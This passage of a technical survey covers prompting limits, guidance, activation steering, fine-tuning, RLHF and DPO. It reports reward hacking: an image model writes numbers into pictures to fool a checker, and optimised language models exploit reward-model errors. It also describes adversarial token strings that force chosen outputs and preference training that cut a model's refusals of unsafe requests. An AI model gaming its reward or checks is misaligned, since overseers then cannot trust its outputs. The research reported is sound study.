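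All of these models are small, and the guarantees apply only to the openings, inputs and measuring rule used in each test. The inputs were requests that followed a fixed template, so a different kind of prompt might reach levels that these requests never produced. Larger models would probably do better, since the Qwen models' coverage of formality rose steadily as model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, although their calibration levelled off well before 14 billion.

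Larger and newer models still have this problem, at least for images. In Cazzaniga's clock test, current image models often failed to show the requested time, but did far better when the prompt included a drawn dial. This suggests that the form of the input can matter as much as the model, though the test did not estimate controllable sets.

### Forcing a particular output

A template covers a tiny part of the space of possible prompts. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) searched that space far more widely. It took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and looked for a string of up to ten tokens, which did not have to make sense, that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one when placed before the passage. For longer strings, the search used the network's own gradients to choose which token to swap in next, so an ordinary user of a commercial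 chatbot could not repeat it.

| Target token | Share of cases in which a string worked |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | at least 97% |
| One of the 75 the model thought most likely | at least 85% |
| A token picked at random by its rank | 46% |

The first two figures hold for all three models in the study, which had between 7 and 40 billion weights, and the third is for Falcon-7b. Strings of four tokens or fewer made some of the tokens the model had ranked least likely its top choice. Among the random targets that the search could reach, the unlikely ones needed strings about as long as the likely ones. A token's low probability under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether another prompt can produce it.

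The percentages are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no working string exists. But the experiment makes control easier by requiring only one token of output and assuming that the model always picks its most likely token.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens. Let $Y_\perp$ be the part of the layer's output, computed from the passage alone, that points away from the target. No $k$ control tokens can produce the target if

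$$\|Y_\perp\| > k\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest size allowed for a token's vector. Each extra token therefore adds the same amount to what the prompt can cancel out. A real model stacks dozens of such layers with other operations in between, and the theorem does not cover the stack.

If a model always picks its most likely token, each prompt leads to one text, so short prompts can't produce every longer text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $50{,}000^{10}$ prompts of ten tokens and $50{,}000^{100}$ texts of 100 tokens, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of those texts. Most of the rest are gibberish, though, and a prompt of a few words can produce a long, famous speech because the weights already store it.

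*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of theory to whole tasks, where one fixed prompt precedes many different questions. It proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method that always worked could also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known. The result concerns the worst case and relies on specially constructed transformers, so it doesn't rule out finding good prompts for ordinary models.

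Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the answer's average probability per token. Attention takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far, and the prompt's share of that average shrinks as the answer grows. But the proof compares probabilities for a fixed answer, while in actual use the prompt also affects the answer's earlier tokens, which influence the later ones. If a prompt makes a model begin a letter in French, the model will continue in French because the text so far is in French.

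A prompt can be so long that a transformer gives nearly the same answers to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. If the correct answers differ, the average loss cannot fall much below $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the loss from guessing between them. The theorem proves that such a length exists for every transformer but does not give its value. Current models can answer questions about book-length documents, so this length must often be well beyond that of the prompts people use.

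Someone who tries many prompts on a set of test questions may pick one that works only on those questions. According to Yu and colleagues, the number of test questions must grow in proportion to the length of the prompt to rule this out. By their very cautious formula, a ten-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 94,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new questions is within ten percentage points of the measured one. The guarantee has to cover every possible string of ten tokens, including nonsense that happens to fit the test. A sensible instruction written by a person probably needs far fewer questions.

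### What retraining can do that a prompt cannot

Developers can also use inputs that can't be written as text. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that takes the place of ordinary token vectors, and training adjusts it while the model's weights stay fixed. Prefix-tuning does the same at every layer. Most prefixes have no equivalent in words, but every ordinary prompt has an equivalent prefix, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

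Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive such a limit from the arithmetic of attention. Suppose that one token gives 60% of its attention to "tomato" and 40% to "salad". A prefix can take up half of the attention, leaving 30% and 20%, but the ratio between the two words stays at three to two. If the layer's output was $t$ and the prefix vector $s$ takes a share $a$ of the attention, the new output is

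$$t' = a\,W_V s + (1-a)\,t$$

where $W_V$ is a fixed matrix of weights. The prefix can only pull the output towards $W_V s$, which is the same whatever the user has written. Retraining the weights can change what the layer attends to.

Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. Retraining the weights taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning failed, because the model kept attending to the smallest numbers first. They conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pre-training but cannot teach a task that needs new patterns of attention.

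The derivation assumes that the prefix leaves the layer's other inputs unchanged. This is true of the first layer, but deeper layers receive inputs that the prefix has already altered, so their attention can shift. The limit that Petrov and colleagues prove is therefore exact for one layer but only suggestive for a deep model. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and more so when the prefix is long relative to the input. Prefix-tuning still performed badly in those experiments, so the paper looks for a cause other than fixed attention patterns. It points out that each prefix vector has to both attract attention and set the direction of the change.

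Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without looking inside the network. They treat a model trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor. The predictor starts with the mixture of tasks from its training and uses the prompt as evidence about which task it faces, so a prompt can narrow the mixture but cannot add tasks to it.

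For example, suppose a predictor has trained on tosses of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. After seven heads and three tails, it gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 67%. Suppose a user wants it to predict a coin whose chance of heads is either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. The right probability of heads is 50% at first and 82% after one head. The predictor starts at 50% only if the prompt contains as many heads as tails, and one more head then raises its prediction to 67% at most. No sequence of tosses in the prompt therefore produces the right predictions, but retraining on such coins would.

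This argument assumes that the model is a perfect Bayesian predictor and that its training data is known. A large language model is also trained on descriptions of coins, bets and probability, and a user could explain the two coins in words. For such models it is much harder to say which tasks lie outside the mixture.

### Guidance in image models

Image models offer a control that works alongside the prompt. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans of Google introduced in 2021, makes each of a diffusion model's noise estimates follow the prompt more strongly. During training, developers leave out the caption for a fraction of the pictures, so that the same network learns to work both with and without a description. At each step of generation, the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

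$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $c$ the description, $\varnothing$ an empty description and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of the noise. The user sets the guidance scale $w$. At $w = 0$ the description has no effect, at $w = 1$ it has the effect the model learned in training, and above 1 its effect is stronger than that.

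Roughly speaking, guidance changes the distribution of pictures from $p(x \mid c)$ to one proportional to

$$p(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w-1}$$

The fraction in brackets measures how much more likely a picture becomes once the model has the description. Guidance favours pictures that are typical of the description but not of most others. The invented figures below are for the prompt "a dog on a beach".

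| Picture | Probability without a prompt | With the prompt, $w = 1$ | With the prompt, $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dog in the foreground | 0.1% | 60% | 88.9% |
| Small dog in the distance | 0.1% | 30% | 11.1% |
| Beach with no dog | 1% | 10% | 0.004% |

At $w = 3$, almost every picture contains a dog, as the user wanted, but distant dogs have also become much rarer, even though they fit the prompt. Raising $w$ usually trades variety for fidelity in this way. At very high values, pictures also tend to become oversaturated and unnatural. The formula for the distribution is only approximate, because adjusting each noisy step is not quite the same as adjusting the distribution of finished pictures. Running the network twice per step roughly doubles the computation.

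Guidance can only strengthen what the network has learned to associate with the words in the prompt. If a model draws 10:10 for every requested time, its estimates for "a clock showing 2:35" and for "a clock" put the hands in nearly the same position. Multiplying that small difference hardly moves them.

### Steering the internal activity

Language models allow a similar intervention inside the network. As a text passes through the layers, each token has a long list of numbers, its activation, which every layer updates. Activation steering adds a fixed direction $v$ to the activation $h$ at one or more layers:

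$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

A common way to find the direction is to run the model on texts that have some quality, such as politeness, and on texts that lack it, then subtract one average activation from the other. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. The method needs no retraining and takes up no room in the prompt, but it requires access to the network's internals. It also relies on the quality corresponding, at least approximately, to a direction in the model's activation space.

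AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford University researchers published in 2025, compared how well prompting and several steering methods could work a given concept into the output of two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. Prompting beat all the existing steering methods in the test, which may be because a prompt can simply name the concept. Steering is more attractive for qualities that are hard to put into words, or when a later message from a user might override an instruction.

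A fixed direction also has the drawback that it pushes equally hard whether or not the text needs it. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a method that measures first. A linear sensor, fitted beforehand to labelled examples, reads a quality such as negativity from the activation as $\zeta = w^\top h + b$. If the reading is above an upper limit $\zeta_{\max}$, the method makes the smallest change that brings it back:

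$$u = (\zeta_{\max} - \zeta)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

If the reading is within the limits, the method changes nothing. But suppose the limit is 5 and $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (2, 1)$, so that the reading is 10. The correction is then $-5 \times (3,4)/25 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, which gives a new activation of $(1.4, 0.2)$ with a reading of 5.

On the language model Llama-3-8B, this method reduced negative sentiment and kept the text about as natural as before. In a simulator, applying it to a robot's control model slowed the robot's movements without lowering its success rate. However, the formula guarantees the sensor's reading, not the quality of the text. If the sensor tracks negative words but misses sarcasm, sarcastic text can still get a perfect reading.

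### The case for feedback during generation

Amo Alonso and Pavone want to extend this pattern of measuring and correcting to every level at which a model operates. They compare models to jet engines and chemical plants, which engineers made reliable without fully understanding the processes inside them, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them continuously. Unlike retraining, a controller that acts during generation can respond to the case at hand.

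Ordinary text generation has no such correction. The model can't revise a token once it has sampled it, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Manta-LM, which Amo Alonso and Pavone present as an example of the alternative, adjusts the whole text at each step, taking the remaining steps into account. By the end of generation, its error was about a tenth of that of token-by-token generation or a text diffusion model. But Manta-LM learns its corrections in a separately trained representation of text, so the result doesn't show that one can add such a controller to an existing chatbot.

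Researchers have demonstrated feedback between layers and feedback over the course of a text, but only separately. Feedback can also occur across a conversation, with the user or another program as the controller, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the formality tests, the models overshot even when each message reported the exact error. Those messages followed a fixed template, and a controller that learned from earlier misses might do better.

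Amo Alonso and Pavone propose architectures with feedback built in from the start and a single controller to coordinate all the levels, since a correction at one level changes the conditions at the others. Neither exists yet. The two researchers acknowledge that the current methods are simple and that classical control theory was not made for systems with billions of variables. A controller also needs a sensor, and although sentiment and speed are easy to measure, nobody has a comparably simple way to measure whether a medical answer is true.

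They also propose that regulators use reachability tests to certify models, and argue that such certificates do not depend on a particular distribution of prompts. The formulas do work with any distribution, but Cheng and colleagues warn that a test's result does not carry over to other inputs or openings. For example, a certificate based on polite requests for formal text would not cover the strings of nonsense tokens that Bhargava and colleagues found.

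## What do fine-tuning and preference optimisation do to a model's outputs?

Fine-tuning and preference optimisation change a model's weights, so the new behaviour appears by default, whereas a prompt or guidance setting works only while the user supplies it.

### Fitting a smaller distribution

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, but trains the model to match the distribution of answers in a fairly small set of examples. Suppose a base model responds to requests with an answer 1% of the time and with more requests the other 99%. If every example contains an answer, a model that fits the examples perfectly always answers. The original 1% affects how far the weights have to move, but not which output distribution minimises the loss.

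Training also pushes hardest on low-probability tokens. When a token appears in an example, the loss raises its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The push is 0.999 for a token at 0.1% and 0.1 for a token at 90%. Because someone else wrote the example, the model doesn't have to produce a rare output by chance before training can reinforce it. Zhao and colleagues describe outside examples as a way to expose a model to behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably.

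The choice of fine-tuning examples can matter more than their number. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts and another on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks. The FLAN version did slightly worse on requests from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of those requests called for open-ended writing or ideas, whereas academic collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification.

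After one pass through the 13,000 prompts, the model's loss on unseen examples got worse, but further passes still improved the ratings that people gave its answers. Loss measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of the examples, which was only a proxy for good answers.

A model trained to imitate people's writing also learns to repeat their errors about as often as they do. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it, but shouldn't state it as fact in half of its answers to questions about it. They also point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

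### From comparisons to a reward

In the basic form of preference data, a labeller reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, and picks one. To turn many such choices into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

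Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. These win rates depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

A single reward per answer can't represent every pattern of preference. If most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits. Rewards also can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. If 55% of people strongly favour one answer and 45% strongly favour the other, the two rewards differ by 0.2, just as they would if everyone found the answers almost equally good.

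Labellers can compare only a small fraction of possible answers, so developers train a reward model to predict the rest. This is usually a language model with a new last layer, which produces one number in place of token probabilities. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which saved time because a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare. In a test with the labellers split into groups, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would.

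### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers could now train the language model to get the highest reward it can. But the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it trained on, and the single highest-scoring answer might be a freak. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced:

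$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The number $\beta$ is the price of each unit of KL divergence. This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the objective as a sum and collecting the logarithms gives

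$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the base model serves as the reference.

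| | Reward | Base model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Average reward | | 0.31 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| KL from the base model | | 0 | 0.15 | 2.68 |

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of C relative to A rises by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, but C remains rare because it started at 1%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is $e^8$, almost 3,000, and C becomes the most common answer. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger reward and a larger departure from the base model.

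If C had started at exactly zero, it would have stayed there whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the starting probability. Real language models give every token a probability above zero, so this strict limit hardly ever applies. Rarity still matters, because an answer has to be sampled before it can be rewarded. Suppose C's base probability were one in a million. The formula with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise it to about 7%. But a training run that drew 100,000 answers to this one prompt, far more than is usual, would have only a 10% chance of producing C at all. Rewarding partly correct answers can partly overcome this problem, as can practice on easier prompts that makes C more likely. Researchers disagree about whether such reweighting can ever amount to a new ability.

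### InstructGPT

OpenAI combined these steps in InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the supervised stage and ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model, which had 6 billion weights. OpenAI then trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. PPO samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model in small steps to make answers that score better than expected more likely. The score included a KL penalty at every token.

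Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3, and when both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Two of the researchers competed to find the best introductory prompt for GPT-3, and labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 used the winning prompt. Careful prompting therefore closed some of the gap, but far from all of it. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

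Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of its trainers. But both groups came from the same contracting firms, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of a particular group of people.

### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling generates $n$ answers and can use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring one, without retraining. If $n$ is 100 in the example above, C appears at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and otherwise the chosen answer is nearly always B. The average reward is 1.63 and the KL divergence is 2.72, both almost the same as with $\beta = 0.25$. But the program has to generate 100 answers to every request, while a retrained model generates one. Developers can also use the chosen answers as examples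 for further fine-tuning, as Meta did with Llama 2.

Researchers long used a simple formula for how far best-of-n sampling moves the distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, not the exact value, as others had assumed. For example, if a model answers yes or no with equal probability and yes has the higher reward, then for large $n$ the output is nearly always yes and the KL divergence approaches $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The formula gives 3.6 at $n = 100$ and keeps growing with $n$. It is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the $n$ draws almost never repeat, which is normally true of long texts.

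The chance of beating a single ordinary answer also has a limit. If the program draws $n$ answers and one more is drawn from the same model for comparison, each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the best. The best of the first $n$ therefore wins at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for $n = 4$ and 94% for $n = 16$, so most of the improvement comes from the first few draws.

### Direct preference optimisation

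PPO requires a separate reward model and constant sampling during training, and its settings are hard to get right. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both by using the formula for the optimum in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

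In the example with $\beta = 1$, training multiplied C's probability by 4.73 and A's by 0.64. The logarithms of these factors differ by exactly 2, which is the difference between the two rewards. So we can recover the rewards a model was trained on from the change in its probabilities, apart from the constant $\beta \ln Z(x)$.

This constant is hard to compute, because it involves a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the formula into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

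$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta(y) = \ln\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer to the given prompt.

Training now looks much like supervised fine-tuning on pairs of answers. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

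In tests with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. It preferred the DPO version's summaries about 61% of the time and the PPO version's 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These differences are modest and the model is small, but DPO is a much simpler procedure than PPO.

In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum if the data determine the reward of every possible answer. But a real dataset usually has only two answers per prompt. DPO gets no information about any other answer, while PPO keeps generating new answers and scoring them.

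### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can improve while both become less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. Suppose that training lowers the preferred answer from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one from 2% to 0.1%. The preferred answer was half as likely as the rejected one and is now five times as likely, but 2.4 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the comparison.

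In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that training a model to prefer an answer can make that answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-token answers. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained the model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability moved mostly to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

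A simplified example shows why training can make the opposite answer more likely. Suppose the network scores these words along a single line from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the network's internal state from "Never" towards "No", which is the affirmative direction. This lowers the logit of "Never" the most and the logit of "No" by less, but it raises the logit of "Yes". Real models use thousands of dimensions, and Razin and colleagues show that the effect is stronger when the model represents the preferred and rejected answers more similarly.

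The same thing happened when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Many pairs contained two similar refusals, and training on them moved probability to answers that complied. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers. The supervised loss does seem to limit the fall in the preferred answers' probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that they lost little probability when training included it, but the paper had no run without it for comparison.

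Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the loss itself. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from both the intended objective and another whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimum of this second objective reduces the answers in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of their reference probability.

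They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write summaries. Of the preferred answers that became less likely during the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that resists the fall in likelihood, this rate stayed at about 51% throughout, so the modified loss prevented the decline but barely improved on the original model.

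Some fall in the probability of preferred answers is normal, according to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The reference model has usually just been trained on those answers, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely. In their experiments, summaries at first improved as the preferred answers lost probability, and got worse only after a certain point. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two models can improve equally on the DPO loss while the lost probability moves to quite different outputs. It therefore matters where the probability goes, and the training loss does not measure this.

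### Recipes since InstructGPT

The stages of InstructGPT are still recognisable in open models, but much of the data now comes from other models. The Olmo 3 reasoning models of 2025 go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the DPO stage, a large Qwen model generated the preferred answers and a very small one generated the rejected answers, without people comparing them. DeepSeek-R1, also from 2025, went through fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions, reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that came largely from the model's own filtered output, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

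In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues find that many recent systems also add late training stages in which a model learns from a stronger or more specialised teacher. This helps preserve what earlier stages achieved, since each new round of training can undo part of the last.

The KL penalty is no longer universal. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several systems that set $\beta$ to zero when an automatic check supplies the reward. Without the penalty, any distribution over the highest-scoring answers is optimal, including one that puts all the probability on a single answer. The penalty remains more common where a learned reward model judges matters of taste, such as the quality of a poem. An automatic check on the final answer to a sum is much harder to exploit than a reward model of this kind.

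### Preference training for image models

The same methods work on diffusion models with some changes. DPO needs the probability of each answer, but a diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of denoising steps, and adding up their probabilities isn't practical. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2023, uses the model's error in removing noise instead. It adds the same noise to the preferred and rejected pictures, then trains the network so that its improvement over the reference model's error is larger on the preferred picture than on the rejected one. Wallace and colleagues applied it to the image model SDXL with hundreds of thousands of human comparisons, and people preferred the resulting pictures to the original model's.

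To use reinforcement learning, developers treat each step of noise removal as a decision and score the finished picture. Many recent image models have no randomness in these steps, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Flow-GRPO, a method from 2025, adds randomness to the steps, generates a group of pictures for each prompt, and makes the steps that led to the better pictures more likely. It raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test in which a program checks whether each picture has the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions.

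This is a large improvement in prompt following, though the training rewarded the model for passing the same kind of check that the test used. GenEval's counting prompts also involve no more than four objects, far below the range of up to 20 in which the Apple researchers found image models so unreliable.

Image models can also exploit a weak check. In 2023, Kevin Black and colleagues trained an image model to draw a given number of animals, using rewards from a second model that can read images. The image model learned to write something like the number into the picture, which earned a high reward even when the number of animals was wrong.

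### Over-optimisation

A reward model estimates what people like, and training hard against it also amplifies its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Because human judgements were too expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and recorded the scores it received from them and from the gold model.

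As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the learned reward kept rising. The gold score rose too at first, then peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold scores for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. At $d = 4$, a divergence of 16, the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ well.

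One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten answers, with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. It picked a muddled sentence about a tornado from 100 answers, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold model also had faults, since it gave 0.55, more than the sponge got, to an answer about potholes that ranked first among 30,000.

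Gao and colleagues consider two main causes. The first is random error in the learned reward, which means that a top-scoring answer owes part of its score to luck, much as the best result in an exam usually overstates the candidate's ability. This makes the true improvement smaller than the learned reward indicates, but under simple assumptions it doesn't make the answers worse. They attribute the decline mostly to the second cause, answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the learned reward may keep rising with length after extra length has stopped helping.

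Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the curve but didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

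Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence of best-of-n sampling with a formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound. The true divergence is close to this bound for long answers, but may be much smaller for answers as short as "A sponge".

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results follow a similar curve. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights to write summaries, using DPO and two related methods. As the KL divergence grew, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries more often at first, then less often. With a weak penalty, the models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall itself.

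Gao and colleagues also left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The best of $n$ such answers lies about $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average, and choosing it costs a KL divergence of roughly $\ln n$. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the divergence. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data carry no information about the rest. If a fraction $p$ of answers is relevant to a given prompt, then for a KL budget $K$

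$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

If there are 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand is relevant, the logarithm is 6.4. In this model, a KL divergence above 6.4 can't increase the gain, and it gives the reward model's errors more influence on the outputs.

The useful budget therefore grows very slowly with the data. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold scores closely fitted a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though for the smallest reward model a curve in $\ln M$ fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted a model's answers without retraining it, and they used no human judgements. If labellers reward answers that only look correct, training can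 make a model worse in a way that none of these experiments would detect.

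## How much new information does post-training have to add?

Post-training can turn a base model into a usable assistant at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training. One explanation is that the base model already contains nearly everything the assistant needs. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as its users want. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

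### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote the answers for another 200 themselves, and added 50 from a collection of language tasks. The questions varied widely, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning.

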